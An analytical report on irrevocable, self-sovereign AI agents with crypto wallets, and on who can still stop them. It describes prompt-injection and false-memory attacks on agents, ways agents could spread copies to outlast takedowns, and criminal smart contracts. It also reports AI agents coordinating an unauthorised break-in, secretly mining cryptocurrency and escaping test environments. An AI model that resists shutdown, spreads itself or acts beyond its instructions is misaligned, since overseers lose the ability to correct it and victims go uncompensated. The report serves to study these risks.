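Makers also worry about other people's power over their agents. A company that supplies a language model can halt an agent by banning its account or withdrawing the model. Online platforms may require proof of identity or prohibit automated accounts, and an agent cannot open a bank account because it has no legal identity.

Blockchains offer some protection from this. Allen and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about wallets and autonomy, accept that a blockchain can ensure that an AI agent's transactions are treated the same as a human's. If a lawful agent has lost its account after a policy change, its builder has an understandable reason to want that protection.

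But sealing an agent off from its maker does little to protect it from platforms. TEE_HEE_HE's makers gave up the password to its X account, but X could still suspend the account. A builder who wants an agent to be independent of platforms needs several hosts, more than one way for it to be paid, and perhaps a model with openly available weights that the agent can run itself. The builder could arrange all of this and still keep the power to stop the agent.

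Privacy doesn't require an unstoppable agent either. A customer who gives an agent tax records or trading plans may want to be sure that neither the host nor the maker can read them. An enclave is supposed to provide this, and it works just as well if the maker can switch the program off without seeing inside.

### Does giving up control pay?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that developers have little reason to build fully self-sovereign agents, because an agent they can't control may stop making money for them. They reply that many of the risks to a working agent come from platforms, which can suspend accounts, limit use and change policies. An agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is harder to disrupt or seize, so they expect it to earn more in the long run.

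Suppose an agent makes a surplus of $10,000 a year. If it depends on one platform and has a 50 per cent chance of closure each year, it will last two years on average and make $20,000. If independence cuts the yearly risk to 20 per cent, it will last five years on average and make $50,000. Its developer may not earn more from the independent agent, however. A developer who took the entire surplus from the first agent would need at least 40 per cent of the second agent's surplus to earn as much.

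Whether the developer gets that share depends on how the wallets are set up. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. If each copy has an independent wallet, the developer gives up both income and control. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can collect everything and keeps control. In the third arrangement, which they call taxation, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one once its balance passes a threshold. They expect shared wallets and taxation to appear first, because both pay the developer.

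Hu and Fangting describe a fictional owner who keeps the keys, collects the profit and calls the agent the "best employee I've ever had: no salary, no sleep, no complaints". Such an owner has no obvious reason to hand over the keys.

Taxation partly reconciles these views, since a program can go on paying its developer after the developer has lost the power to stop it. But the developer still couldn't change a failing strategy, or rescue the reserves before the agent wasted them. That would be a serious drawback for most businesses, and they can get most of the benefit Qu and colleagues describe by spreading an agent over several platforms while keeping the keys. Developers seeking profit therefore have reason to make an agent irrevocable mainly where customers won't hand over their money on any other terms.

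The sums at stake were also small in early 2026. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They put the running cost of one inexpensive model at about a dollar an hour, which would come to $168 for a week of continuous use. They concede that self-funding is difficult in the near term, but expect agents to manage it first in narrow kinds of work, as costs fall.

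### Art, experiment and conviction

Some people want to release an agent whether or not it makes money. Qu and colleagues compare them to the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free software project GNU, which all began as experiments. Bitcoin is the closest parallel because no single party can switch it off, but it follows fixed rules and doesn't make its own plans. The Web and GNU are weaker comparisons, since people run that software on machines they control.

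Nous Research called TEE_HEE_HE a social experiment and described it partly as liberation. The announcement describes AIs as "genuine subjects" with their own values and a right to refuse requests. It also defines property as whatever one can independently defend, and presents the enclave as a way for an AI to defend its secrets. The tone is playful, and the makers do not argue that the model really has interests. They also arranged to get the passwords back after a week, which suggests they did not believe they had freed anyone.

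Some prominent supporters of blockchain technology dislike the idea. In February 2026 a developer who uses the name Sigil described an agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin replied, according to ForkLog, that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. Buterin wrote that, for now, doing so means producing "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people. Buterin had spoken at the 2025 summit about useful roles for AI in decentralised systems, so the reply was not a general objection to combining the two.

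Some people go further than Sigil. They told Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, as art or from conviction. Writing in September 2026, Ball suspects that such releases may one day count as crimes, "or at least grave sins", but he considers the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable. He doesn't name the people who told him of these plans, and they may not carry them out.

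Still, some of them are well funded, and commercial caution may not stop them. Qu and colleagues also doubt that legal risk will deter people who act from ideology, curiosity or malice when releasing an agent is cheap. Someone with enough money and conviction could give the example agent its $250,000 without expecting to get any of it back.

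## What is lost when nobody can stop or repair an agent?

When a computer system does damage, organisations follow a routine known as incident response. The US government's guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers detecting an incident, containing it, removing its cause and restoring what it damaged. Responders also have to work out whose system it was and what went wrong, and the victims want their money back. Nearly all of this depends on somebody being able to look inside the system and change it, which the maker of an irrevocable agent has deliberately prevented.

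Delay is expensive even when the agent is small. Buyers lose $2,000 a day to the example agent, so stopping it on day 40 instead of day 1 raises their total loss from $2,000 to $80,000. If nobody stopped it and buyers kept coming at the same rate, they would lose $5 million in the 2,500 days before the agent's savings ran out. Nelson and colleagues, whose guidance is for organisations that control their own machines, write that recovering from an incident now often takes weeks or months.

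### Working out what happened

Detecting an incident early requires somebody to be watching the agent, and an agent that has lost its owner, like those Hu and Fangting describe, may have nobody watching it. Its payments on a blockchain are still public, but the accounts have no names attached. Marino and Juels point out that observers may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent made a transaction (*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, 2025). The first warning about the example agent would probably be complaints from buyers who had already lost money.

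Investigators then have to find the cause. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), they need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The example agent might be selling a worthless token because its maker told it to raise as much money as possible, because a stranger planted a false instruction, or because the model wrongly thinks the token is valuable. The sales would look the same on the blockchain in all three cases. The agent's memory and written reasoning might show which explanation is right, but investigators can't read them inside the enclave.

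Outsiders can still learn something about the agent. If the maker published the program, anyone can read it, whereas many companies keep their code private. The inference provider may have kept the agent's queries. A careful maker could also have written the program to publish its own logs, but nobody can add that feature after launch.

Tracing a failure takes more steps when agents hand work to one another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, warns that the agent that began a task may not be to blame. The fault could lie in the data another agent received, a malicious agent or tool, garbled communication between agents, or how somebody set up an agent.

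After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators had a cooperative operator. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI to study how its agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Virtually all their data came from one week in July, although Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, notes that agents had been using such boards since May. METR, the evaluation group that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants future investigators to have more access, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists as the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Nobody could hand over the example agent's transcripts. Investigators could run the published program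 again, but it might behave differently without its accumulated memories.

### Containing the damage

Responders normally cancel passwords, disconnect a machine or kill a process. They can do this because most online services can withdraw the access they grant. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that no service can withdraw the access a blockchain key gives. A company that suspects a thief has copied its key can move the money to a new account, but it needs the key to do that. Only the program has the example agent's key, so responders would have to ask the outside companies the agent depends on to cut it off.

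A partial cut-off may only postpone the harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it, and warns that responders who lift containment too early will face the same threat again. Suppose X suspended the example agent's account for 30 days and then restored it. The agent would have spent $3,000 on upkeep, but it would still have its wallet and whatever fault made it sell the token.

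Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, in which containment could mean shutting down networks or power supplies that everybody uses. A small agent can create a milder version of this problem. If its host can stop it only by switching off a machine that other customers share, those customers lose service too.

Stopping the agent may also not stop what it has made. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings however it sees fit and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep attracting victims after somebody shut the agent down. If the example agent sells its token through such a contract, stopping the agent on day 1 would end the advertising but might not end the sales.

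Some losses happen too fast for an off switch to prevent. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after the attacker secretly gave it a command. They also report that the agent behind the $450,000 loss described earlier was trying to send somebody a $100 tip. A person with an off switch could at best have prevented the next transfer. Off switches are mainly useful against harm that continues or recurs, as it does with the example agent.

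### Repairing the agent and paying its victims

An operator might repair an agent by deleting a false memory, correcting the program or replacing the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they work, treats blocking a harmful event, repairing the agent and repairing its descendants as separate tasks. Anyone who claims a full recovery should identify the affected descendants, test whether the bad influence is gone, and disclose what they could not inspect. If the agent is sealed, an outsider may be able to block a harmful event, but correcting the program doesn't work because the key-release service would not release the keys to the new version.

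An agent could in principle repair itself. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks for trouble after each of the agent's actions. If one of its rules detects an incident, the agent halts the damage, tries to restore a safe state, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. None of this requires a human, so it would still work inside an enclave. But the checks catch only the kinds of incident that the rules describe, and the model that made the mistake also helps to write the new rule. If somebody faked an incident, the agent might adopt a harmful rule that nobody could remove.

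Compensation usually comes from an operator with money or from a bank that can reverse a payment, and a blockchain has no equivalent of the bank. The example agent has $250,000, which would be more than enough to compensate its early victims if anyone could reach it. The table assumes that the agent earns nothing and keeps spending $100 a day, and that the price of ether stays the same.

| Day the agent stops | Buyers' total losses | What the agent has left |
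|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $249,900 |
| 40 | $80,000 | $246,000 |
| 119 | $238,000 | $238,100 |
| 365 | $730,000 | $213,500 |

After day 119, even seizing everything the agent owns would not repay all the buyers. The longer the agent runs, the more they depend on being able to sue somebody else, and whether they can is a question of law.

### How a well-meant agent goes wrong

Attackers can manipulate an agent through anything it reads. In a prompt injection, they hide an instruction in a message or web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the owner. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on an agent built with ElizaOS that had an X account and a wallet. The agent sent 0.001 ether in response to a reply on X asking for money, first on a test network and then with real funds. The attack stopped working once they marked outside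 text as data and told the model not to obey it.

Planting a false memory worked better. ElizaOS agents stored past conversations from all their users and platforms together. Patlan and colleagues inserted an invented exchange through Discord, and the agent later redirected a payment that someone requested on X. The warning about outside text didn't help, because the model treated the false record as its own history.

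They then built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks, and tested four commercial models on it. Prompt injections almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but planted memories succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time on the most advanced reasoning model. Retraining was the best defence. Of 121 memory attacks on a small open model, 85.1 per cent succeeded before additional training and 1.7 per cent afterwards, although these were simple, single-step tasks. Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30 per cent of the attacks.

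The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well resist attacks better, but a sealed agent doesn't necessarily benefit from them. If the model's weights are inside the enclave, the agent keeps the model it had at launch, including any weaknesses that attackers discover later. The example agent buys its inference from a provider, which might improve the model without anyone touching the agent. But nobody can delete a false memory from the agent's enclave, and the provider might withdraw the model that the program calls.

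Sometimes an agent follows bad instructions exactly. Marino and Juels mention research suggesting that an agent told to maximise reposts on X may learn that abuse attracts the most attention. An owner who saw this would rewrite the goal, but nobody can do that for a sealed agent, so its maker has to foresee every such shortcut before launch.

Ordinary bugs become permanent too. Ezell and colleagues describe faults in the scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools. For example, an agent may fail to correct an error because the scaffolding never passed it the full error message. Developers usually fix such faults in an afternoon. In a sealed agent, a bug that misplaces a decimal point could make every payment the wrong amount until the wallet is empty.

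An agent might also turn to crime to make money. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent trying to maximise its income may discover that spam or phishing earns more than honest work, even if its maker never intended this. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wrote, an agent can try a fraud, see how much it earns and improve it.

Qu and colleagues offer this as a prediction and have no observed case of an agent drifting into crime. The nearest incident that Marino and Juels report happened at Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This is a single case from development, but it makes the prediction harder to dismiss.

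### Agents released to do harm

The makers of all the agents in the previous examples would presumably have wanted to stop them. Someone who builds an agent for fraud wants it to keep running, and sealing it prevents the police, rivals and even a repentant builder from stopping it. A maker with good intentions can be persuaded or required to keep an off switch, and would probably use it if a stranger hijacked the agent. A criminal will ignore that requirement, so stopping a malicious agent depends on people who had no part in launching it.

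Computer scientists worried about programs like this well before language models could run them. *The Ring of Gyges* (Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, 2016) described "criminal smart contracts", which pay a reward for committing a crime. Criminals find it hard to trust one another and cannot sue over a broken promise. A smart contract removes the need for trust because it pays automatically when somebody meets its conditions.

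The contract needs a way to verify who committed the crime. Allen and colleagues explain the idea with a harmless example, a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. The claimant first records a detail of the plan, such as "red balloon", in a form that nobody can read or alter, then reveals it after the deed. If news reports mention a red balloon tied to the monument, the claimant must have known in advance, and the contract pays.

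A language model can do the last step better than a fixed program because it can judge whether a news article matches a phrase. Allen and colleagues add that a model could assess how much stolen company information is worth or how effective a campaign of harassment has been. A contract that used a model could therefore reward a wider range of crimes. Marino and Juels go further, imagining an agent that writes the contract itself, offers the reward from its own wallet and finds new uses for the proceeds. Police could not predict what such an agent would do by reading its code, as they can with a fixed contract.

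The model is also a weak point in the scheme. Allen and colleagues suggest that the services that connect contracts to models should refuse requests that look criminal. A question about a red balloon looks harmless by itself, so the service would need to see the contract that sent it. Somebody could also set up a service without such checks, and services with them would sometimes refuse honest users.

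Allen and colleagues present this as a future risk and give no real example of such a contract that uses a language model. Juels also contributed to all three works, so they are one line of research rather than independent warnings.

### Why keep an off switch

The general argument for a shutdown option is that developers cannot yet verify that a model will behave as they intend in every situation, and some faults appear only after launch. People can switch off a misbehaving agent without knowing the cause, which they would need to know to repair it. Qu and colleagues say that alignment training, which teaches a model to respect legal and ethical limits, reduces the risk of crime but is not a complete safeguard. If they are right, giving up the shutdown option means relying on training that will sometimes fail.

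Recent evidence supports the premise that agents exceed their instructions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and by how much the agent tried to conceal. Its examples of overreach include breaking out of test environments, getting around safeguards and taking resources the agent was not supposed to use. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did several of these things over several days.

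These incidents show that capable developers can fail to anticipate what their agents will do. Many happened in tests or inside AI companies, where agents have unusual freedom, so they can't be used to estimate how often a small trading agent would misbehave. An off switch helps only once somebody realises they need it. OpenAI could stop its agents throughout, yet Redwood Research notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

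People's ability to shut agents down may also be limiting what agents can do today. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR assessment, covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary, METR found that these agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not make those deployments robust against active attempts to shut them down. Anyone who makes an agent irrevocable deliberately gives it some of the protection against shutdown that those agents lacked.

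The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Gruetzemacher quotes, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that nobody can stop could meet that definition as soon as it launches, even if it behaves perfectly. Gruetzemacher reserves the term for catastrophic risks, and the example agent is far too small to pose one, but its maker has still accepted in advance a situation that other developers are trying to avoid.

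### A switch can be stolen

Defenders of irrevocable agents reply that an off switch is itself a danger. A thief could steal it, a rival could bribe whoever holds it, and a government could use it to shut down an agent that had broken no law.

Hu and Fangting imagine such an attack in a story about a system that passes agents to an heir when their owner dies. Attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead, and the system hands over her agents before she finds out. The designers respond with more witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks. Each addition brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary, and makes a convincing false identity more valuable. The story illustrates how any procedure for taking control of an agent will attract people who want to take control dishonestly, though as fiction it is not evidence of how often they would do so.

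The harm from a stolen switch depends on what the switch can do. If it can only halt the agent, it gives a thief no more access to the money than it would give the maker.

If the example agent ran an honest business that just covered its $100 a day, a malicious week-long halt would cost it $700 in income. If it were selling the worthless token instead, a week-long halt would save buyers $14,000. On these figures, the switch would do more good than harm if more than one use in 21 were justified.

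The calculation leaves out the agent's customers, who might lose far more than $700 if the agent stopped in the middle of a trade or while they were relying on its service. A badly timed halt could then be the larger danger, and the maker would have good reason to restrict who can use the switch and when. That danger is a much weaker reason to leave out the switch altogether.

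## Who outside the enclave can still cut an agent off?

Even if an agent's maker leaves out the off switch, the agent still has to buy from companies that can refuse to sell. The example agent's suppliers differ in how fast they can cut it off, who can persuade them to, and how many bystanders the cutoff would hurt.

### The machine, the connection and the model

The host can stop the example agent in seconds by switching off the machine, without anyone's permission. But it may never have a reason to. Hu and Rong point out that someone who rents out hardware through a decentralised compute market cannot know what is running inside the enclave. Somebody has to trace the agent to that machine and tell its owner. The company that connects the machine to the internet could act just as fast, but it would also need to be told about the agent, and it might disconnect the host's other customers too.

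A company that runs its own agents can get a much earlier warning. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its procedures after the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An enclave's host can't monitor an agent this way because the host can't read the agent's reasoning.

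A compute market also affects how long a shutdown lasts. If one owner refuses to run the agent, the market can match the same program to another machine, and the key-release service would give the keys to any machine that passes its checks. But somebody has to order the new machine, and the example agent can't do that once it has stopped. It has no copies to do it either, so it would stay off until a sympathiser restarted it.

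The inference provider is better placed than the host to notice a problem, because it receives every question the agent asks. It can close the agent's account on its own initiative or after a complaint, without affecting other customers.

It could still miss the fraud. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight every time, twelve sometimes and twenty never. These were specially designed attempts at sabotage, so the figures don't carry over directly to fraud. But a request for a cheerful advertisement for a token would probably look more innocent than sabotage.

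The example agent would stop at once if it lost its model provider, unless its program could switch to another. Qu and colleagues list several services that sell inference or computing power for cryptocurrency, so an agent that could switch might resume work quickly. An agent that holds its own weights does not need a model provider, but it needs a more expensive machine.

### The companies that issue its money

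The issuer of a stablecoin can block an address from sending or receiving it, and can do so very quickly once it has decided to. On 23 March 2026 Circle blocked 16 addresses in a single action, and their owners immediately lost the use of their USDC, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*.

The two largest stablecoin issuers freeze money under different conditions. Tether (2026) does so at the request of police and other authorities, and says it works with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries. In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses, and it says it has frozen more than $4.4 billion in total. According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, agencies often ask before starting formal legal proceedings, and Tether sometimes acts on its own analysis without any request. Circle writes in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026)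 that it freezes USDC only when an authority legally compels it to.

A large theft soon tested Circle's policy. On 1 April 2026, hackers whom investigators link to North Korea took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform. *Circle's Impossible 230M USDC Choice* (The Defiant) reports that the hackers moved roughly $232 million in USDC through Circle's own transfer system over six hours, in more than 100 transactions, and that Circle did not freeze it. They then exchanged the USDC for ether, which Circle cannot freeze. DL News (2026) reports that smaller companies did freeze some of the stolen assets, and that a former Drift trader has started a class action accusing Circle of knowingly letting the thieves use its services.

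Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that it would create a "moral quandary" if a private company froze money at its own discretion, as Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*. Circle also says that the tools to act faster already exist, but the laws to authorise it do not.

The opposite danger is that Circle freezes innocent businesses. Nine days before the theft, it had blocked 16 addresses. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, found that they included the working accounts of unrelated businesses and that the freeze stemmed from a sealed civil case in New York. AMLBot adds that Circle gave the owners no notice. One address belonged to a bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains, and the freeze stopped all USDC withdrawals to Ethereum through it. Circle had reportedly unblocked five of the addresses by 28 March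 (Basu, 2026, *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*). If ZachXBT is right, the same policy led Circle to freeze apparently innocent businesses because of a court case and to let thieves go because nobody had obtained an order in time.

A freeze would stop the example agent from spending its $200,000 in stablecoin but leave it $50,000 in ether. If it spends $100 a day, the ether would last another 500 days, in which buyers could lose a further $1 million. The agent could keep running for longer if it took payment in ether. The freeze would still preserve $200,000 that might one day compensate buyers, as much as they lose in the first 100 days.

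The agent's wallet is probably large enough to attract a freeze. Issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets holding about $2.5 billion by the end of 2025, according to a count by the analytics firm Elliptic, cited by ForkLog. That is an average of about $440,000 per wallet, although a few very large wallets may account for much of the total.

Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can also restrict an account, for instance when the police ask. This seriously hinders a thief who wants cash, but it matters much less to an agent whose suppliers all accept cryptocurrency, because the agent may never need a bank account.

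### The validators of the blockchain

Validators, the computers that check and record a blockchain's transactions, can sometimes do more than an issuer to cut off an agent. Hu and Rong write that a validator that refused to process particular transactions would break the network's rules and face a financial penalty. This applies to one validator acting alone, but a large majority of validators can change the rules.

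A blockchain's validators can sometimes cut an agent off from its funds, as Sui's validators did to a thief in May 2025. The thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and the validators froze $162 million before the thief could move it, according to Jakobson in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The thief had already moved the rest, more than a quarter of the total.

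Cetus then asked for a vote on taking the frozen money back without the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation, which organised it, set these rules:

- Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters had committed to the network. The foundation's own stake did not count.
- Holders of more than half the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes.
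- Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days, but could close after two if the result was certain.

The vote closed early, with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour. The resulting software update let another address act as each of the thief's two accounts, but only for one transaction per account, which the developers had specified in advance. The money went into a wallet that required four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and an outside auditor held two keys each.

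Ethereum's users were much more divided in 2016 over reversing the theft from The DAO. Jakobson recalls that the decision to restore the money fractured the community. The people who objected kept the unaltered blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, where nobody reversed the theft.

Ether can sometimes be frozen too. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council with emergency powers. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of $292 million stolen from Kelp DAO the weekend before, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Nine members approved the freeze, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that police had supplied information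 about the thief's identity and that Arbitrum said no other users were affected. Afterwards the thieves reportedly began moving other money from Ethereum's main network to Bitcoin.

Most blockchains have no code ready for freezing money. Bybit (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, examined 166 blockchains and found such code in 16. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* reports that another 19 could add it with minor changes. These findings fit a complaint, repeated by Allen and colleagues, that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

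The safety of the example agent's $50,000 in ether therefore depends partly on which network holds it. But the Arbitrum council was protecting more than a thousand times as much money, and the Sui validators more than three thousand times as much. Validators are unlikely to organise a vote, let alone risk splitting a blockchain, over an agent that sells a worthless token.

### The platform where it finds customers

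X could suspend the example agent's account after a single complaint. Hardly anyone else would notice, and X could reverse the suspension if it was a mistake. TEE_HEE_HE apparently lost access to its account about a day after launch.

Suspending the agent's account may help victims more than freezing most of its money would. The agent finds buyers only through that account, so an early suspension could prevent most of the victims' losses, even though the agent would keep running and keep its money. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually a memecoin, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its policies.

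The table compares what each party could do to the example agent, assuming that it earns nothing afterwards.

| Who acts | Does the agent stop? | Do buyers stop losing money? |
|---|---|---|
| Host or internet provider | At once, until somebody restarts it elsewhere | Mostly, though a smart contract could go on selling the token |
| Inference provider | At once, unless it can switch to another | Mostly, with the same exception |
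| Stablecoin issuer | After 500 days | No |
| Exchange | No, if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency | No |
| X | After 2,500 days | Mostly, unless it finds buyers elsewhere |
| Validators who freeze all its money | When its prepaid services run out | Only if they also block sales of the token |

### An agent that copies itself

An agent on a single machine is easy to stop once somebody finds the machine. Stopping it is harder at Level 3 of Qu and colleagues' scale, where the agent rents new machines and copies itself, its keys and its memory to them.

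Whether a Level 3 agent survives depends on a race. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which other people remove them. If both are constant rates per copy per day, the expected number of copies after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

With 0.3 new copies and 0.2 removals per copy per day, the number of copies grows by about a tenth each day and doubles in about 7 days. If responders raise removals to 0.4, it halves in about 7 days. Even at that rate, a thousand copies would take about ten weeks to fall to one.

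Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival, because a small group can die out by chance. If every copy has the same independent chances of spawning and being taken down, a line that starts with one copy eventually dies out with probability λ_takedown / λ_spawn. In the first case that is 0.2 / 0.3, or two in three. For a line that starts with ten copies, it is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 per cent. Responders therefore gain most by acting while there are few copies. A maker could remove most of this early risk by launching ten copies on the first day.

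Copies are expensive too. Suppose the example agent could copy itself, each copy cost $100 a day, none earned anything, and their number doubled every 7 days. The $250,000 that would keep one agent running for nearly seven years would run out in about 55 days, when there would be about 250 copies. Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computing the only built-in limit on how far such agents can spread. More copies would need more income, but 250 copies selling the same worthless token would compete for the same buyers.

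Qu and colleagues also treat removals in their race as separate events, but copies may depend on the same service. If every copy of the example agent bought inference from the same provider, closing one account would stop them all. The same is true of a key-release service that they all need when they start. Copying can protect an agent from losing a host, but the agent would need alternative suppliers to survive the loss of a service that all its copies use.

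### What agents have managed in tests

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. In the best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, with ten attempts at each task. But Black and colleagues scored the tasks separately, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out, so a model could do well without completing the whole sequence.

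The 2026 paper reports the first test that required agents to carry out the whole sequence of breaking into another machine, copying their own weights and supporting software onto it, and getting the model running there. The paper distinguishes a system's ability to copy itself from its tendency to try. For irrevocable agents the ability matters more, because makers who want an agent to spread can instruct it to.

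A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported an experiment in which an AI-driven program spread across an isolated network of varied machines. Individual agents often failed, but the program kept spreading because other copies kept trying and the network of copies had no single point of failure. The model was small enough to run on one graphics chip. Nobody outside was trying to remove the program, so the experiment measured only the spreading side of Qu and colleagues' race.

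*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, is more cautious and rates autonomous replication as "speculative". It counts RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability and another 2025 study as weak evidence for it. It correctly notes that neither study showed an agent copying itself over a long period without human help while also having to find resources and avoid detection. But its verdict rests on 2025 studies of models that are now well behind the best available, and the experiments of May and June 2026 fill part of the gap.

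An irrevocable agent with money may also need less skill than these tests require. It can rent a machine instead of breaking into one. If it buys its inference, as the example agent does, it needs to copy only its program and memory, not a huge file of weights. Keeping the copies running while companies and police tried to remove them would be harder. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside the leading AI companies could not yet do that.

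### Several parties acting together

Even if no single party can stop an agent, as its makers may claim, several acting together might be able to. How many are needed depends on which of the agent's suppliers can replace one another. The example agent needs both its host and its inference provider, so if each independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to cut it off, the chance that it stops is 75 per cent. An agent with five hosts and five inference providers, which can run on any one of each, stops only if all five hosts or all five inference providers agree. At the same odds, the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

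These figures apply only if the suppliers decide separately. If all ten followed a single authority or a shared blacklist, the chance would rise from 6 per cent to 50 per cent. Coordination therefore matters most against agents that have spread widely.

The successful freezes on Sui and Arbitrum depended on coordination, and both networks had a known group of people with the power to act and a rule for deciding when they had agreed. An agent's hosts, model providers and token issuers usually have no such group or rule, and they may be in different countries. Circle argues, under the heading "No Single Chokepoint Can Carry the Weight", that wallet providers, exchanges and issuers should share the work. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Circle's interests, because the company faces a lawsuit for failing to act alone.

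Responders would also have to agree on what they were dealing with. In a RAND exercise, people playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. Enclaves would make it harder to identify who was behind such an attack.

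Qu and colleagues expect centralised control to reduce the number of self-sovereign agents but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread over several providers and countries. That reduction would still matter a great deal to victims, since a tenth as many fraudulent agents would cause far fewer losses. But Qu and colleagues argue that a few agents that are hard to shut down and can copy themselves could do disproportionate damage, as early malware did.

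For the worst case, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studied what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The paper considers three options:

- **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
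- **Shutting down the internet.** The most workable method might be to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI might not need them. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables.
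- **Releasing other AI programs** to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative, and people could lose control of those programs too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and would do enormous harm to everyone. Governments would do better to prevent such a crisis, and to agree in advance with companies and other countries on faster local responses.

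The study deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, although Vermeer thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. They would be enough against an agent that runs on one machine. They become less useful as an agent spreads to more machines, so a plan for using them would have to be ready before the agent copied itself.

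## Can the chip maker switch an enclave agent off?

The example agent pays its host and its inference provider. It also depends on the maker of its processor, although it never deals with that company directly. Anyone who checks the agent's attestation relies on the chip maker's certificates. Hu and Rong nevertheless count the chip maker among the parties that cannot intervene, because it designed the enclaves so that it cannot enter them remotely.

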